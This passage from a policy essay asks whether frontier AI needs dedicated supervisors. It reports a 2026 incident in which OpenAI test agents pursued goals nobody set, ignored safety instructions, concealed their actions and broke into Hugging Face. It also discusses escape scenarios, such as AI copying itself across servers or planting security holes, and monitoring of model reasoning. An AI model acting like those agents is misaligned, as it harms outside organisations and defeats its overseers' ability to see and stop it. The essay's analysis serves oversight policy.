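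The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The most prominent attempt to draw a lesson about it came from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, is about the OpenAI incident. The brief defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or shut it down. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could cost people control of an AI system. The system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents this. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), all three were present that summer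 "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel's main conclusion is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep control of agents, particularly as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. The immediate lesson it draws is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern is that current training methods may produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, ignore safety instructions they have understood, and hide what they do. If so, better security would help for a while, but agents might eventually learn to plan around it.

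This conclusion is more modest than some of the headlines about it. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. By the panel's definition, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several weeks but could still stop them once it understood what they were doing. Bengio's three conditions were all present and the result was a serious break-in, so they cannot be sufficient for a disaster. The agents' capabilities and what they can reach must also matter a great deal. The House of Lords Library notes that experts still disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

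The autonomy premise depends only on the evidence about late detection. If agents can act for weeks before their developer understands what they are doing, there is a case for having someone watch them more closely, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

### "The incidents were contained"

One objection to new regulators is that the existing system worked. OpenAI found the activity, stopped it and published a long account. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Anthropic voluntarily looked for problems and reported what it found. The tests also ran without protections that both companies use for their released models.

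OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can, on its own, do much of what the autonomy premise calls for. It already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring when its stronger models use tools in tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

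But the estimate was made with hindsight. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that being able to spot trouble in one agent's record does not mean being able to raise a useful alarm across millions of them. Calling the intrusion "contained" also understates it, since it reached other companies. OpenAI intervened in early July, but it fixed the wrong problem and restarted the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face came after that. The objection shows that good monitoring might work, but not that companies will reliably do it without anyone checking.

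### "A company is always responsible for its agents"

Another objection is that talk of autonomy helps companies avoid responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators that if they concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions, they could end up building the company's defence for it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the UN brief. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces no norms. They also object to reading the agents' messages as evidence of intentions.

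The critics have good support on the law from Reed and colleagues, who report that data protection authorities have consistently refused to accept an algorithm's autonomy as an excuse. For instance, the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this.

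Responsibility is not quite absolute. In practice, regulators are often more lenient with a firm that followed their guidance and had sensible procedures. Where the law treats an agent like a faulty machine, liability depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took suitable precautions. OpenAI might once have argued that nobody could have foreseen its agents organising themselves through a message board. Any developer will find that harder to argue now, so the law may become more effective on this point with each incident that companies disclose.

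This objection is right about blame, and it is compatible with the autonomy premise, which concerns who can see and stop what an agent does. If anything, the objection strengthens the case for supervision. If the real causes were impossible test problems, missing safeguards and a warning that did not reach the right people, an official with access to the company's staff and documents would be well placed to find them.

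### "Existing law already covers this"

Breaking into another company's computers is already illegal, and several US authorities have opened inquiries into the OpenAI incident. But laws written with people and products in mind are hard to apply here. Computer-crime offences generally require someone to have gained access knowingly, and no human directed the agents' individual steps. Product law mostly applies once a company sells or supplies something, and the main model involved was for internal research. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

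Hugging Face could still sue. Tucker and colleagues think liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action, without appealing to contested catastrophe scenarios. The UN brief describes liability as an established way to make companies bear the costs of unsafe activity, but raises difficult questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care for advanced AI, and losses too large for one firm to cover.

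The size of the loss probably matters most in choosing between liability and supervision. Courts can put a price on the kind of damage done in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably afford to pay for it. For incidents like these, the threat of a lawsuit might make developers much more careful. But a victim cannot sue over an intrusion it does not know about, and at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases did not know until Anthropic told them.

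## Speed: when AI helps to build its successors

Agents that act for weeks before anyone understands what they are doing would be a problem even if AI stopped improving. But AI is still improving, and the speed premise is that it does so too fast for ordinary regulation to keep up, partly because developers now use AI to build more AI.

Fast progress, AI research automation and recursive self-improvement are different things, though people often confuse them. A developer can make fast progress without help from AI, just by buying more chips. AI can also do much of the research without making progress fast or starting a self-improving loop, if the remaining problems are hard enough.

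Fast progress makes detailed rules go out of date. Automation takes people out of the work, including the staff a supervisor would have questioned. Recursive self-improvement would make the past pace of progress a poor guide to the future, so a regulator that kept up this year might not keep up next year.

### Whether anyone can define self-improvement

Some proposals would pause or ban recursive self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could enforce this. He accepts that making a single bounded improvement differs from improving the process that generates further improvements, but he doesn't see where the line falls in practice. It isn't obvious whether such a rule would cover a company that uses a coding agent to tidy up its training software, or one that lets the agent run experiments and select the best results.

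In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. An improvement loop needs some signal of what counts as better, and something has to revise that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot currently produce equally good signals for every layer of its own construction. On this view, companies have automated particular tasks, while people still supply much of the judgment that connects them.

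In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, tries to separate routine AI development from recursive self-improvement by asking which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This question seems more promising for a regulator because officials can inspect a configuration. For example, they could find out whether an agent can change its successor's training data and whether a person approves the change.

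Anthropic's definition is stricter. According to The Decoder, the company counts self-improvement as full only when an AI system designs its own successor without human help, and it said in June 2026 that this had not happened. The definition is fairly clear, but a law that relied on it would probably apply too late. A company could also avoid the law by having one person approve whatever the system proposed.

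A threshold can also be defined by results. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

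Lorica's objection is strong against a ban, because a company needs to know what is forbidden, but it is weaker against supervision. A supervisor can ask how much of the research AI is doing and how fast models are improving without first deciding whether to call the result self-improvement.

### The feedback model

Whether the feedback loop would keep accelerating by itself is partly a mathematical question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems could keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

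Let *A* be the level of AI software. If *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. In a simple version of the model, the improvement in software per unit of time is

dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

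Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, A^(φ−1) · L^λ. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises unless φ is at least 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and that *L* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more or better artificial researchers. Replacing *L* with *A* gives

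dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

and a growth rate of A^(φ+λ−1). Progress speeds up without limit only if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is less than 1, growth slows down.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.8 and φ = −0.3, which add up to 0.5. Progress then slows down even though AI does all the research, because each doubling of *A* takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 17, 24 and 34 months.

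If λ stays at 0.8 but φ rises to 0.7, their sum is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months, the next 8.5, then 6, 4.2 and so on. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total. Automation causes the acceleration here, because with a fixed human staff and the same φ, the doublings would slow down, taking 12, 15 and then 18 months.

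Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation of research could lead to an intelligence explosion or not, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find. An explosion therefore doesn't necessarily follow from a machine able to design better machines, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

Nothing physical can double infinitely often, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that real conditions usually slow growth long before that, which produces an S-shaped curve. This might not reassure a regulator much, because the curve could flatten only after four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement. Those doublings take about seven years when the sum is 0.5 and two and a half years when it is 1.5.

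### Scarce chips and stubborn tasks

The simple model leaves out the computers on which researchers test their ideas. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling the labour then raises total research effort by only about 41%, which in effect halves λ from 0.8 to 0.4. With φ at 0.7, the sum of λ and φ is 1.1, which is still above 1, but the infinite run of doublings now takes about 15 years instead of less than three and a half.

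If AI labour cannot make up for missing experiments at all, extra artificial researchers would eventually have to wait for chips and would contribute nothing. Growth would then depend on φ alone, and would slow down if φ is 0.7. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

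Tasks that are hard to automate have a similar effect. Even if AI did nine tenths of the research work instantly, research would go only ten times faster if people had to do the remaining tenth at the old speed. That tenth might be what Cunningham and colleagues call "taste", the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing.

AI may also run out of improvements in the areas where it helps most. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can make only one of them cheaper, it can cut the total cost by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the other part. At the time, a spurt would look much like the start of an explosion.

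Better AI loosens the limits on research by earning its developer more money to spend on chips and data. This feedback loop already operates inside AI companies, though it is slower than one that runs entirely in software.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the broader work that the economy needs. This would only partly reassure a regulator, because it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded.

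In work published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that a self-sustaining loop would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents was roughly 9%, though it had been rising. They described both the data and the model as very uncertain.

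### METR's study of Anthropic

In November, METR published better data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, including results for unreleased models.

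*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, making direct comparisons misleading. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving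 its models about twice as fast as before, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

There is also some dispute about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, and little change otherwise, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A forum user who redrew METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the points quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

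The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the 80% figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. Outsiders cannot properly check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

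Doubling the overall speed of progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. In Cotra's rough calculation, progress depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows as before, researchers have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times.

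This agreement is interesting, but it shouldn't be given too much weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI is helping them. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and chips.

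### What the companies report

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

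A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is striking, but it doesn't show how much faster the work is going. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and helped with nothing else, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also assists with the rest. It could be smaller if companies mostly hand over work that wasn't slowing them down, or give agents experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

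Counting output can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes* from July, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large effect but far less than eightfold.

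### Tests of whether agents can do research

Most tests of automated research ask agents to improve a fixed score that a program can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks, such as optimising small models at the level of OpenAI's old GPT-2. But a score cannot show whether an agent can choose its own hypotheses or recognise that an approach has failed. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Acceptance is also weak evidence, because reviewers often disagree and a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted.

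Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

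The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and compiled finished papers, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main problem was poor judgment. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the researchers had started with, then dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent used half of its credits. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not rethink the project. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures.

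Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind rather than on steadily improving a score. This uncertainty seems to explain the difference between their result and METR's fairly well. If most of the work at Anthropic is steadily improving known metrics, agents without much research judgment could still speed it up a great deal.

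The two sets of findings are compatible. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. On the first point, Salvaggio notes that developers now train models specifically on problems with answers a computer can check, so improvement on benchmarks made of such problems may not extend to the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

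Data from ordinary work also give some reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of estimates of the longest task AI can complete with an 80% chance of success. The estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as high as a figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as high as one from inside Google. This is a good reason to distrust benchmarks as a measure of what AI can do in an office. It is a weaker reason to dismiss METR's comparison of Anthropic's past and present, because a measure that always exaggerates can still show a change of pace if it exaggerates by a similar amount throughout.

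### An acceleration, and possibly an explosion

The evidence supports the claim that progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks, and that AI is probably a large part of the reason. It does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

In the feedback model, progress speeds up when AI first takes over a large part of the research, because the supply of labour jumps. This happens whether φ + λ is above or below 1, but if the sum is below 1, the effect later fades as ideas become harder to find. We therefore can't tell a lasting explosion from a temporary spurt after a single year at double speed. A pace that kept rising for some time while chips and staff grew no faster than before would be better evidence of a lasting explosion.

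METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration, and Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that AI was making more important contributions by itself. Both reports make an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was a year ago, and some forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier as a result. But a bottleneck might not be visible until a company reaches it.

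GovAI's September 2026 paper, whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of the risks of automating AI research. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Since developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper argues, citing evidence it calls preliminary, that this might overcome both diminishing returns and the bottleneck created by tasks that are hard to automate.

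An explosion would bring forward both the benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries, and its dangers. GovAI's examples of the dangers include pandemics that people start with the help of AI, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and large-scale disruption of jobs. These could also happen without an explosion, but an explosion would leave less time to develop vaccines, fix security flaws or retrain workers.

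Loss of oversight is more closely connected to automation. If AI systems do nearly all the research, people may know little about how the next model was made, and a flaw in one generation could influence the design of the next. GovAI worries that highly capable systems could then irreversibly escape human control. The incidents of 2026 involved agents doing much narrower work, but they show how long a developer can take to notice that something is wrong.

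The remaining concern in the paper is power. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead over rivals would be equivalent to two and a half years at the old pace. A modest lead could therefore become decisive. Other countries might be tempted to intervene before that happened, or one company or branch of government might escape the usual checks. A supervisor inside the company could warn the government that this was happening, but could do much less about a government that wanted the advantage for itself.

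### Time to build and time to check

A regulator can tell whether it is keeping up by comparing two lengths of time, without first settling whether an intelligence explosion is coming. The time to build is how long a developer takes to produce a model different enough to need a new assessment. The time to check is how long an outsider takes to assess a model and report the result to someone who can act on it.

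Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the newer model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR published its review on 8 May, so the review took roughly as long as the gap between the two releases. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but thought that the report's own evidence did not adequately support it.

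The next case was slower. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the warning came 16 weeks late. By then Anthropic had newer models in use.

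The table compares three rates of building with an annual review and with a four-month check that starts on the day a model comes into use.

| A new model every | New models in one annual review period | Newer models by the end of a four-month check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4 |

If developers produce a new model every six months, an annual reviewer misses some things, but a check that takes four months still describes the latest model when it is finished. If they produce one every three months, the check describes the previous model. If they produce one every month, the check is four generations out of date. Any problem it finds may then have affected all four later models if developers use each model to build the next.

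Counting new models is a crude way to measure change. It can overstate change, because some new models are minor updates, but it can also understate it. If Anthropic really did make two years' progress in one, an annual review now has to cover twice as much change as before, even if the number of releases is the same. The period being measured should also start before release, because developers use their newest models internally first.

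Checking may also be getting harder. Cotra reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already pass nearly all the available tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Evaluators therefore have to write longer, harder tests and have less time to run them.

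Supervisors could check a model faster by following it during training, and perhaps by using AI to read the records. Neither would be enough if new models came every few days. But a company's procedures generally change more slowly than its models, so supervisors who could no longer assess every model could still find out who has the authority to pause the research and whether they have ever used it.

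## Irreversible harm and the case for acting beforehand

If a safety check finishes four model releases late, the damage is limited as long as people can still repair what went wrong in the meantime. But some harm may be irreversible, and in those cases governments can't fall back on their usual approach of waiting for a problem to appear and then legislating.

### What counts as irreversible

Irreversible harm is harm that later correction, compensation or repeal cannot undo. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in some sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. He suggests two meanings that are more useful. An action may close off choices that people would want later, once they know more, or it may destroy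 something so distinctive that nothing else makes up for it, such as a species.

Irreversibility is also separate from size. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a week could cost billions, but the banks would reopen and the government could compensate their customers. A death in a car crash is irreversible, yet ordinary regulation handles such deaths fairly well, because investigators learn from each crash and make the next one less likely. So an irreversible harm calls for a new kind of regulator only if it is also too large for society to let it happen once and learn from it.

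A slow recovery does not show that recovery is impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a civilisational catastrophe, argues that anyone who calls a loss permanent should explain why the realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable. This seems a good test for the outcomes that people most often call irreversible.

Mass death is irreversible for the victims, but civilisation could rebuild after a pandemic that killed ten million people. Only extinction, or something close to it, would make rebuilding impossible.

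Loss of human control over AI comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls it "strict" when the damage is extreme and nobody can contain it, and "bounded" otherwise. By that definition, the incidents of 2026 were bounded. The report suggests that there may be few ways to reach extinction, and that the scenarios tend to be unclear because they depend on so many unknowns. Bengio and colleagues describe some ways recovery might fail. AI systems could copy themselves across the world's servers, as computer worms do, or hide security holes in the software they write and exploit them later. Competing companies and governments could also hand AI systems so many decisions that nobody could practically take them back, even if the systems never schemed. However, AI runs on chips that need electricity, so people could stop it as long as they could find the right machines and manage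 without them.

It is harder to judge whether entrenched power would be irreversible. The erosion of checks and balances that GovAI fears may not be permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen when the ruler died, the public revolted or soldiers refused orders. To make a dictatorship permanent, AI would have to keep it from falling in any of these ways, perhaps by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders. That is conceivable, but it is a prediction about many decades of politics.

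Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible act. It may not lead to irreversible harm, particularly if the model is weak. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and usually gives up that option before anyone fully knows what the model can do.

### Why paying afterwards may not be enough

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

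- Knowledge: if companies understand the risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies.
- Ability to pay: a company that could not pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit: victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or may each have lost too little to sue. This also favours regulation.
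- Administrative costs: courts only have to act after something has gone wrong, while regulators work all the time, so this usually favours liability.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion might cause an accident costing $100 billion, and so could pay only a tenth of the damage. The accident has a 1% chance of happening this year, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society half a percent of $100 billion, or $500 million on average, so the developer ought to take it. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to the company, and a purely self-interested management would skip it.

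In this example the developer takes only precautions that cost less than a tenth of what they are worth to society. If it also has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, the fraction falls to a twentieth. In the model in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses its precautions based on its expected liability, which is the chance of an accident times the chance of a lawsuit times the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

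A company that could pay only a tenth of the damage from an accident would usually still spend more than a tenth of the right amount on safety, because the first precautions tend to be the most effective and it would still take those. If doubling safety spending always halved the chance of an accident, the company would spend about 32% of the right amount, and accidents would be about three times as likely as they should be.

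This problem may be small for ordinary accidents, whose damages the largest developers could pay, but it is large for the harms in the irreversibility premise. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, more than any AI developer could pay. In the worst cases there might be no working court to hear the claim, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a company that expected to escape it.

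Compulsory insurance is another possible answer. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such requirements may make companies more careful, but may also keep out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. An insurer could not cover a $10 trillion loss either.

Regulators also have a weakness in Shavell's 1983 model. They cannot see how much harm each company might do, so they set one standard for all, and the safer companies take too much care while the more dangerous ones take too little. Supervision is partly an attempt to avoid this, because dedicated officials can treat each company differently. Shavell also found that combining regulation with liability is often best. Officials can then set a lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard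 requires.

### The value of keeping options open

Irreversibility also gives governments a reason to wait before allowing something, even when it looks worthwhile on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. If people preserve a forest this year, they can still clear it next year, when they may know more about its value, but they cannot reverse a decision to clear it.

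The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a government must choose between allowing publication now and waiting a year, with benefits and harms measured in the same units. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that the model is safe and brings a benefit of 50, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and causes a harm of 150. If the government waits, researchers will find out during the first year whether the model is safe.

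| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) | 20 |
| Wait a year but learn nothing, then publish | (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) | 10 |
| Wait a year and publish only if safe | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
| Release now in a form the company can withdraw | 10 + (0.8 × 50) | 50 |

Waiting and learning is worth 40, while publishing now is worth 20. A simple comparison of benefits and harms still favours publishing now, because it only compares 20 with nothing. The difference of 30 between waiting with and without learning is the "quasi-option value" of not publishing yet, in the sense of Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). Waiting has this value because the harm is irreversible. If the company could withdraw the model before it did any harm, publishing immediately would be the best choice, as the last row shows.

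Under Arrow and Fisher's conclusion, an irreversible action can still be justified. In this example, waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 10 but avoids harm of 150 if the model is dangerous. The government should therefore wait if the chance of danger is above about 7%, and otherwise publish now.

The option value could also be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. If nobody would learn anything from a delay, the option value is zero.

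AI raises a more specific difficulty, because people may learn about a technology only by using it. An oil company drills test wells to find out what lies under the sea, and a model has to exist before anyone can fully test it. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how quickly the first steps yield information.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who must decide how fast a company may scale up a technology. Scaling up teaches people about the technology but cannot be undone, while waiting also teaches them something but delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know how much the company knows privately, or how strongly its interests differ from society's. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up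 in each period, adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and leaves the company free to go slower. The result assumes, among other things, that officials can measure how far the technology has scaled. The paper leaves open where the limits should be and how to enforce them.

They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is reasonable, though the lack of significant harm so far doesn't show that the risk was small when the letter was written.

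### Delay costs lives too

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before the evidence is complete. Weak versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and Sunstein (2002) finds them quite sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*. Strong versions require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003) rejects these in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because they lead "in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. If a strict AI rule delayed a cancer drug, a strong precautionary principle would forbid the rule as well as the AI.

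*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this objection furthest. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

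The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and it depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give 33%. The calculation also counts only people alive today. A higher life expectancy doesn't make it acceptable to impose the gamble on people who would refuse it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is often a few years if the initial risk is substantial. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone would have to decide when to pause and make sure every company did, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

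His daily death toll can be used to estimate how many lives a delay would lose. Suppose superintelligence would end all these deaths on arrival, which is about the most generous assumption one could make in favor of speed. A month's delay would then lose about 5 million lives, or 0.06% of the world's population. The delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A year's delay would have to cut it by about three quarters of a percentage point.

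Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) replaces the strong principle with a narrower recommendation that regulators buy an "option" to prevent a harm later when it is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. Supervision is closer to such an option than a ban is, because it causes little delay until officials intervene.

### Small chances of enormous losses

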